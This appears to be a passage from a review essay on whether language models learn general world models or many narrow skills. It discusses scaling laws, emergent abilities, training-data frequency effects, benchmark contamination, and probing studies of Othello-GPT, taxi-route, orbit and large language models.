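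Michaud and colleagues built a small artificial dataset of this kind from 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network receives 100 binary digits and has to determine whether three particular digits contain an odd number of ones. Each puzzle uses its own three digits, and a marker in the input indicates which puzzle to solve. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

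Results on real text are messier. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on a given token usually fell at several model sizes rather than just one. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that most tokens draw on several skills. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because enough small steps can approximate almost any curve.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues conflicts more clearly with the quantization model. Under that model, $\alpha$ should equal $s$ when network size limits how many skills the network can hold, and $\beta$ should equal $s/(s+1)$ when the text is the limit. The original $\alpha$ of 0.34 gives a predicted $\beta$ of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The refitted $\alpha$ gives a prediction of 0.26, but the refitted $\beta$ is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly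 notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

The skills need not be narrow, either. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model typically treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) proposes a version in which a fairly small set of routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, supports many others, and loss still follows a power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments in which power laws appeared even though the training data had no explicit power-law structure. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence for either general understanding or separate tricks.

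The idea that networks learn common things before rare ones has better support. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks at controlled frequencies into the training text of OLMo, an open language model, in versions with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger versions learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. A simplified experiment suggested that smaller models forget rare tasks between examples. A small network picked up a rare task briefly each time it appeared, then lost it when training returned to the common tasks, even though it could learn the rare task when trained on it alone. A larger network retained enough from one example to build on it at the next. More text about a rare subject may therefore do little for a model that is too small to retain what it learns.

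### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Such a jump does not by itself show that a model has started to understand the world.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of error is the same at each token, a model that gets 50 percent of tokens right gets 0.1 percent of answers right. That share rises to 11 percent when the model gets 80 percent of tokens right, 35 percent when it gets 90 percent right, and 90 percent when it gets 99 percent right. The model's accuracy on tokens may have improved steadily,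 but a graph of its correct answers stays nearly flat and then rises sharply.

The choice of metric explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on MMLU and a Chinese exam with the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. The results still improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where changing the metric doesn't remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. Models may also learn gradually before their answers improve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks slowly built up useful internal features while their answers remained poor, then mastered the whole task at once.

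For the dispute about understanding, whether the jumps are real matters less than whether a new ability brings others with it. In the 500-puzzle experiment, every skill arrived in a jump and was extremely narrow, while a general ability could improve gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, many of the surprising abilities were uses of a single shared ability to pick up from the prompt what kind of answer should come next, which is more modest than understanding the world.

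### How performance follows the training text

A model that has learned to multiply should multiply 23 about as accurately as 24. Razeghi and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training text is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the least common tenth, though even those appear millions of times in the text. It was also more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23. On addition, GPT-J got 88 percent right, and the gap between the most and least common tenths was 17 points.

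Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier for people too, and this probably accounts for part of the gap. But when GPT-J converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, it was almost perfect after eight examples, with very little difference between common and rare numbers. A near-perfect score leaves little room for a gap, but it is also what one would expect from a model that had learned the rule.

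*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence in 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. Across 4,029 concepts, performance rose by a fixed amount each time the number of training examples was multiplied by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times as many pictures of a bird add 10 points of accuracy, going from 40 to 70 percent takes a thousand times as many. The pattern held in a model trained on a set of 200 million images after removing the 50 million that most resembled the tests.

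This result has less bearing on language models than the paper's title suggests. A general understanding of birds isn't enough to work out what a particular species looks like, so both readings predict that recognising a species will depend on having seen it. The effect of how often something appears in the training data is more informative when a model could work out the answer from what it already knows.

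In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, at many points during training. Brazil has about 15 times the area they list for France, but France appears three times as often in the training text. A model that picks the more frequent name will therefore say France. The shortcut is reasonable, since larger countries are generally mentioned more often.

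Small networks, with 163 million weights, began by picking the more common name. Later they picked by position, always preferring the country mentioned first or always the one mentioned last. Some eventually picked the right country, depending on the data:

- When none of the training text, or one part in ten thousand, consisted of sentences that state such comparisons, the networks never got past choosing by position.
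- At one part in a thousand, they went through both shortcuts and then learned the task.
- At one part in a hundred, they went straight from the more common name to the right answer.

When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, the preference for common names weakened and the networks learned the task sooner.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a later family of open models, which had no such help. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-weight version learned after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight version after 400 billion.

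This is some of the better evidence that large-scale training leads to understanding, because training first produced a shortcut and then replaced it. On the many-skills reading, scale multiplies shortcuts, but on this one task it removed two. Even the largest model, however, struggled with some of the nine comparisons Chan and colleagues tried, which also covered people, films and universities. It may have lacked the facts rather than the ability to compare them. The analysis also measures only whether a model's choices follow the true values, not how the network makes those choices. The small networks could have memorised the pairs, since the main experiments tested them on pairs from their training text. They also continued to do better when the right answer was the more common name.

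### Documents that show how to do something

Counting words shows what a model's success depends on only if the researcher guesses which words to count. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) started with the model's answers and looked for the training documents that contributed to them. The direct way to test a document's contribution is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from how the document and the answer would each shift the model's weights. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller, later stage of training and trained the model again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

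They applied the method to 5 million training documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Forty of the questions for each model asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. Another forty required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving for $x$.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions with different numbers, and many of the top documents for these questions contained code or text that shows how to calculate a slope. Individual documents also usually mattered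 less for mathematical questions than for factual ones.

So the models had learned something like the formula for a slope and could apply it to new numbers. This is strong evidence against the idea that they store an answer for each question, but weaker evidence against the serious form of the many-skills reading, in which calculating slopes could be one of the skills. Ruis and colleagues mostly found influence shared within a type of problem, and they leave open whether models can learn several types from the same material. Code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents for all the mathematical tasks, which suggests that models can. The models already got these tasks right at least 80 percent of the time, so the study provides little evidence about how they deal with problems they can barely solve.

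Razeghi and colleagues found dependence on particular numbers, and Ruis and colleagues found general procedures. These results are compatible because a network could learn the steps of a calculation from many documents and still carry them out more reliably on numbers that appeared more often in its training data.

### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, in which test questions and their answers appear in the training data, is the extreme case of dependence on the training text. If a model can solve half the questions on a test and has also memorised the answers to a randomly chosen fifth of them, it scores 60 percent and appears better than an uncontaminated model that can solve 55 percent.

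Ruis and colleagues cite several studies that found a high share of common benchmarks in pretraining data. Developers usually check for this contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the test. According to one study cited by Ruis and colleagues, this check misses rephrased questions, which can still affect a model's score. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that when developers keep their training text secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned how to get an answer or has retrieved it from memory.

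The line between contamination and learning is hard to draw exactly. Training on an exact copy or close paraphrase of a test question clearly spoils the test, while training on a page that explains the method clearly doesn't, because students learn that way too. Problems that differ from the test question only in their names and numbers are harder to classify. A model trained on a thousand of these may have learned the method, or it may have learned to recognise one family of problems, and its score on another problem from that family would be the same in either case.

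Ruis and colleagues found that answers present in the training text had little influence on how models handled simple mathematics, which is reassuring, but the same may not be true of hard benchmark questions. A model needs a stored answer only when it lacks a reliable method, so memorised answers probably matter most on the questions that people find most impressive.

### What developers have scaled since 2024

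Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text in 2022, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion, about 24 times as many, in 2026. In the refitted formula, this increase reduces the data term from 0.075 to 0.024, so even unlimited text could reduce the loss by only another 0.024. These figures are rough, because the formula comes from much smaller training runs on a different collection of text. Still, they make it hard to attribute all the abilities that models gained between 2022 and 2026 to the quantity of text.

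Developers also train on more text for reasons that have little to do with new abilities. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, which is about the best ratio for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now often go far beyond this ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 had been trained on 5 trillion tokens by the end of its main training stage, or about 156 per weight.

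The supply of human writing also limits training. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with a trillion weights should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 trillion weights should train on 292 trillion, nearly nine times what DeepSeek-AI used. Repeating text is an imperfect substitute for new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to argue that repeated passes create no new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on both the size of the network and the amount of unique text. In the example with $s = 0.5$, doubling the number of skills would take 2.8 times as much unique text.

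If models learn mainly separate skills, a shortage of new text should hurt their performance most on rare subjects. Researchers could test this by training models on the same total number of tokens, but varying how much of the text is repeated, and comparing the models' losses on common and rare subjects.

Sutskever says the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and is being followed by a return to research "with big computers", according to an article in Transformer. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. But developers have changed what they scale, putting much more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models compute for longer before they answer.

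Reinforcement learning depends less on the stock of human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. But it needs a supply of tasks with answers that can be scored, which favours mathematics and code. Outsiders don't know what commercial models were pretrained on, so it is difficult to tell from those models whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled every stage of training. After reinforcement learning, models reliably applied an ability in a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that context. For the same amount of computing, adding a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 percent over reinforcement learning alone.

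A model's performance can also change a lot with no further training. When GPT-J was given two examples in the prompt instead of none, its accuracy rose from 5 percent to 36 percent on multiplication and from under 2 percent to 88 percent on addition. It can't have learned to add from two examples, so much of the improvement probably came from recognising what sort of answer was wanted.

Extra computing at answer time can have effects of similar size. If a model solves a certain coding problem in 20 percent of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89 percent of the time. A program that can pick out the working attempt, for instance by running tests, therefore raises the score from 20 to 89 percent without any change to the model. Reasoning models do something similar within one long answer when they try an approach, check it and start again.

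Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer computation multiply one another's effects, so no fixed share of the gains belongs to data. For example, if better pretraining raises the success rate of a single attempt from 2 percent to 20 percent, it adds 18 points when the model gets one attempt per problem. If the model gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, the same pretraining raises the score from 18 percent to 89 percent, a gain of 71 points. The best way to measure how much a model has learned from text is therefore to test it straight after pretraining, with one attempt per question, before reinforcement learning and longer computation affect its score.

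## Small models trained on worlds whose rules are known

Nobody knows all the rules behind a web-sized text collection, so nobody can check directly whether a language model has recovered them. Some researchers therefore train small networks on sequences from a world whose rules they know, such as the moves of a board game, the turns of a taxi ride or the positions of a planet. The network learns to predict the next item, as a language model does with tokens, but is never given the rules. The researchers can compare what it has learned with the rules that produced the data, and they know exactly which cases were in the training data.

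### Othello from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs, one player black and the other white, on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can trap discs in several directions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

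In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Four of the board's 64 squares hold discs from the start, so each move is one of 60 tokens, such as C5. The network had to learn for itself that C5 is next to C4, that there are two colours and that discs flip. One version was trained on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On unseen games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

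Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network can't have been repeating games it had memorised.

Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a crow outside a window. The crow hears two Othello players call out their moves but can't see the board. After many games, it starts calling out legal moves itself. The players then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position.

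Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network represented the board internally. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to see whether some piece of information can be read from them. Here the probe classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer it misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26.2 percent for the same kind of probe trained on the activations of an untrained network. This comparison matters because a flexible probe can compute part of the board itself from traces of the moves.

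Information that a network never uses doesn't count as a world model, so Li and colleagues changed the information and watched what happened to the predictions, which is like moving one of the crow's seeds and listening to its next call. They chose a square and adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe read an altered board $B'$, using the step

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

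where $\mathcal{L}$ is the gap between the probe's reading $p_\theta(x)$ and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Ordinary training changes the weights in this way. Here the weights stayed fixed and the activations changed. Li and colleagues repeated the edit in each of the last five layers, because later layers also use information about the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

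Across 1,000 positions, the network's predicted legal moves differed from the correct moves for the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, counting both missing and wrongly included ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. These cases are the best evidence in the study because the network can't have stored responses to boards that never occur, so it must have computed the moves from its representation of the board.

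Only probes with two layers worked well at first. Linear probes, which just add up weighted activations, never got below 20 percent error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents discs as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, not as black or white. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn or to the opponent on white's turn, and no weighted sum can express that condition. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reads the board almost perfectly, so the probe itself does very little computation.

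Others have reproduced the main result. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, steered the network's moves by editing its activations along directions that linear probes had found. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout.

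### Many local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier findings as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board, then uses the board to predict legal moves. This leaves open how the network carries out each step. It might have one general routine for following a line of discs, or many rules that each cover a few squares. For example, one rule might flip B1 if a player places a disc on A1, the opponent has B1 and the player has C1. The same pattern one row up would need another rule.

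*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a later attempt to reverse-engineer the network, favours the explanation that it learned many local rules. This supports the many-skills reading less than it seems to, because a complete list of such rules is quite short. Each rule for legal moves specifies an empty square, a direction and the number of opposing discs to trap. There are only 960 possible combinations, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of them applies. A network with 25 million weights has plenty of room for that many rules.

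A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that local rules may be close to the best solution for a network like Othello-GPT. An ordinary program can store one rule and apply it to every square, but Othello-GPT has a fixed series of layers, so it may have to store the conditions separately for each square.

Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, even on impossible boards, so the local rules don't refute the claim that it has a world model. But the rules show that a network can model one small world well without finding the general rule that a person would state. A person who knows that rule could play on a board with 100 squares, while the 960 local rules would cover only part of it.

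### A street map from taxi directions

Testing whether a network's moves are legal can make it look better than it is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that has no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability still makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

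Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The starts and destinations came from records of real taxi rides, and a program generated the routes. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

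All three networks gave a legal next turn almost every time. When the start and destination had not appeared together in training, the shortest-route network found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. A probe could read the current intersection from each network's activations in more than 90 percent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues added two stricter tests. The first compares routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network did this for 10 percent of pairs, the traffic network for 5 percent and the random-walk network for 50 percent. The second test compares routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations. Here the network should allow some continuations after one route but not the other. The random-walk network identified nearly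 all of these differences, while the other two identified fewer than a quarter.

The test with matching situations is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The detour test is easier to interpret. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

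| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The fall from 99 to 69 percent is worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1 percent chance of a detour, about 68 percent of such routes will have no detour at all. So the network probably failed on nearly every route with even one. If the same network had received the new intersection as a starting point, it would almost certainly have found a way to the destination. It could plan a route from nearly anywhere but couldn't recover from an unexpected turn. (For that reason, the theorem about general agents doesn't cover it.)

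Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, adding false streets only when a route couldn't otherwise fit. The random-walk network's map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with errors added at the network's own error rate, was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map. But this was the network that coped well with detours, so a network can navigate well even if the map its routes imply is incoherent.

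The same tests found a similar difference between two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random games. The championship version treated most pairs of openings as different even when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately when experimenters forced unexpected moves. The random-game version passed the tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. So the evidence that Othello-GPT has a coherent world model applies mainly to the version trained on random games.

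Random sequences probably help because they include strange situations that experts and sensible drivers avoid. A network can predict sensible behaviour without learning what happens in those situations. The random datasets were also much larger (91 million walks, compared with 2.9 million shortest routes), but size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the traffic network learned from 31 million routes and its performance still collapsed.

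### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same step.

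A network with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems extremely well. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, it doesn't look at activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others when the data allow several. The test works like this:

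1. Choose a candidate world model. For Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different simple function of the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
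5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions from copy after copy, and whether orbits in different states get different ones. Compare the results with those of a program that receives the true state.

A network that works from the Newtonian state should behave much like the comparison program, but this one often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

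Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict force. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the search on the comparison program's predictions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

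The search returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the results show only that the network's predictions are inconsistent with one another, not that it uses these formulas as laws. The comparison in the larger test also favours the program, which received each planet's mass directly. The network couldn't work out the mass from the positions, because a planet's own mass barely affects its path in these simulations. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. The test on our solar system avoids it because they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

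Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello, using five types of network whose top predictions were legal at least 99 percent of the time. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training on next moves seems to have taught the networks enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not always the full board.

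Training on moves produced an incomplete model of the board, but that model evidently still helped with new tasks. After further training, a transformer (the network design that most language models use) could tell which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent without the earlier training on moves.

### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and colleagues' result could mean that this kind of network can't learn Newtonian mechanics, or that something in their set-up made it less likely to. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried three changes to the set-up, none of which included the law of gravity.

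The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, it had no information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough ordering of the tokens, in which a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or forces. They therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

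This caused a different problem. When the network fed its own predictions back in as input, small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With both changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with tokens.

The model still predicted orbits as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to past positions. When it was given 100 of them, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the force, $R^2$ was about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the last two positions, $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

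The reason is visible in the equation for a short time step $\Delta t$:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms, $2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1}$, continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term contains the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the force to predict the next position.

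Smooth coordinates and noisy training made the predictions accurate, but only networks given the shorter input learned Newton's mechanics. The network given 100 positions predicted long stretches of orbit better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer who selected networks for accurate prediction would therefore have kept the one that fitted ellipses. This counts against the argument that better prediction leads to deeper understanding.

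The study shows that a general-purpose network can represent the force, so the earlier failure wasn't due to a basic inability. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler world, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. They also looked for the force with linear probes and didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their network would apply what it had learned to new problems. Their restriction also suits physics better than language, because the meaning of a sentence in a novel may depend on something that happened 200 pages earlier.

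### Hiding the intermediate states

A network's training data can matter as much as how far back in its input it can use information. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built abstract worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another according to a strict rule. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. They withheld 5 percent of the transitions from training, choosing ones that a learner could deduce from the rule and the other 95 percent.

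Networks that saw every state along a path learned all the training transitions but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Making the network 17 times larger didn't help, nor did using a larger world or training for longer. In 64 percent of their errors, networks of this kind gave the state that a different action would have led to.

Detkov and Thomson then trained networks on the same paths but hid the intermediate states from the input. Average accuracy on withheld transitions rose to 96 percent for three kinds of rule: one action undoing another, two actions giving the same result in either order, and two actions adding up to a third. Hiding the states makes the rules useful because the network has to combine actions to make a prediction, whereas it needs to remember only one transition when the input shows every state.

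The improvement had limits. No version learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. Some withheld facts depended on other withheld facts, so deducing them took more than one round. After training on paths of two actions, a network got 95 percent of the facts that took one round, 49 percent of those that took two and 15 percent of those that took three. Training on paths of four actions raised the score for two rounds to 95 percent.

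The same method worked to some extent with real language models of up to 4 billion weights. Detkov and Thomson trained them further on facts about 512 people with invented names, then tested them on relationships the training text didn't state directly. The models almost never identified grandparents correctly after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but did so 73 percent of the time after training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The second kind of sentence nearly states the answer, though, and when Detkov and Thomson removed such sentences in an abstract world, accuracy fell from 92 to 50 percent. The models didn't learn from either wording to infer that Ines's child is Dana.

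Othello-GPT also had to predict moves without seeing the board positions between them, which may be one reason it learned to represent the board. The taxi networks never saw the intersections along a route either, but two of them collapsed, so hiding the intermediate states isn't enough when the training sequences leave out most of the world.

### Text-based environments

Games and orbits are far from ordinary language. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on five environments in which both actions and results are text, such as WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model received an agent's actions so far and had to predict the environment's response.

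With enough training, the models captured how the environments behave, and they improved predictably as data and model size increased. Using one of these models to check actions improved the results of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, by 5.5 percent on WebShop. In SciWorld, an environment with simple science tasks, giving an agent this kind of training before reinforcement learning improved its results by 15 percent.

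The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training records covered, which fits the difference between random walks and shortest routes. The 2025 preprint of *From Word to World* reports that the models kept track of an environment's state over long sequences when their training had suitable coverage. Because the models were trained on records from these environments, the study is good evidence that a language model can learn to simulate a text environment, but much weaker evidence that training on web text teaches it to do so. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* similarly describes training on interaction records as a way to improve on what a model learns from general text.

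### From one small world to many

Accurate prediction does not always require a coherent world model. The taxi and orbit networks both predicted accurately without one. The orbit network lacked one despite very favourable conditions, with a simple law, no noise in the simulated motion and 20 billion tokens on a single subject.

The results also create a problem for the middle position that world models form where a few strict rules generate endless cases. Orbits meet that condition, but training on them didn't lead to Newton's law. Ellipses also describe orbits compactly, and they were good enough for the predictions that training rewarded. A better condition would also require the training data to contain many cases where the easier rule fails. Random Othello games and random walks provide such cases for many shortcuts. Most writing has a purpose, as a taxi ride does, and people rarely describe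 the pointless alternatives. But a large text collection also includes arguments, mistakes, bug reports and accounts of failed plans, which may provide cases where the easier rule fails.

These results don't show that large and varied training fails. Each orbit network was trained only on orbits, so it got no benefit from the fact that Newton's law also explains tides and falling objects. A language model is trained on texts that cover all of these and state the law outright. If general representations are useful because they apply to many subjects, they are least likely to appear in a small network trained on a single world. The successes don't necessarily carry over to language models either, since few subjects offer anything like 20 million random games with strict rules.

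Two small checks suggest that training on text about a rule may not be enough for a language model to use it reliably. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues gave models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements only 21 percent of the time. In the orbit study, three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of their answers were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data. The test covered only five solar systems. The prompt also didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise which law applied,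 rather than failed to apply it.

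## What has been found inside large language models

Researchers also use probing and intervention, the two methods that revealed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, to look for specific knowledge in models trained on web text.

### Reading a model and changing it

A linear probe for a city's latitude, for example, estimates the latitude as $\hat y = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ is a set of weights that the researcher fits to examples. If the probe also works on cities that the researcher left out of the fitting, the activations carry information about latitude, but the model may not use it.

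Only an intervention, which changes the activations while the model is running, can show whether the answer depends on them.

A probe can find a representation in a model's activations even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, received passages of Spanish that never named the language. The word "Spanish" was readable from the model's activations whatever the task, so a probe would have given the same positive result each time. Replacing the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed the model's output on only some tasks. Asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.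 But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The model must also have represented the language in some other form, or it couldn't have gone on writing Spanish.

### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. On places left out of the fitting, the probes for the largest model, with 70 billion weights, had an $R^2$ of 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Similar probes recovered the release dates of songs, films and books.

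A probe could produce such a map even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn a location for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Leaving the country out raised the average error from 7 percent to 16 percent. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, because categories for larger regions could have the same effect.

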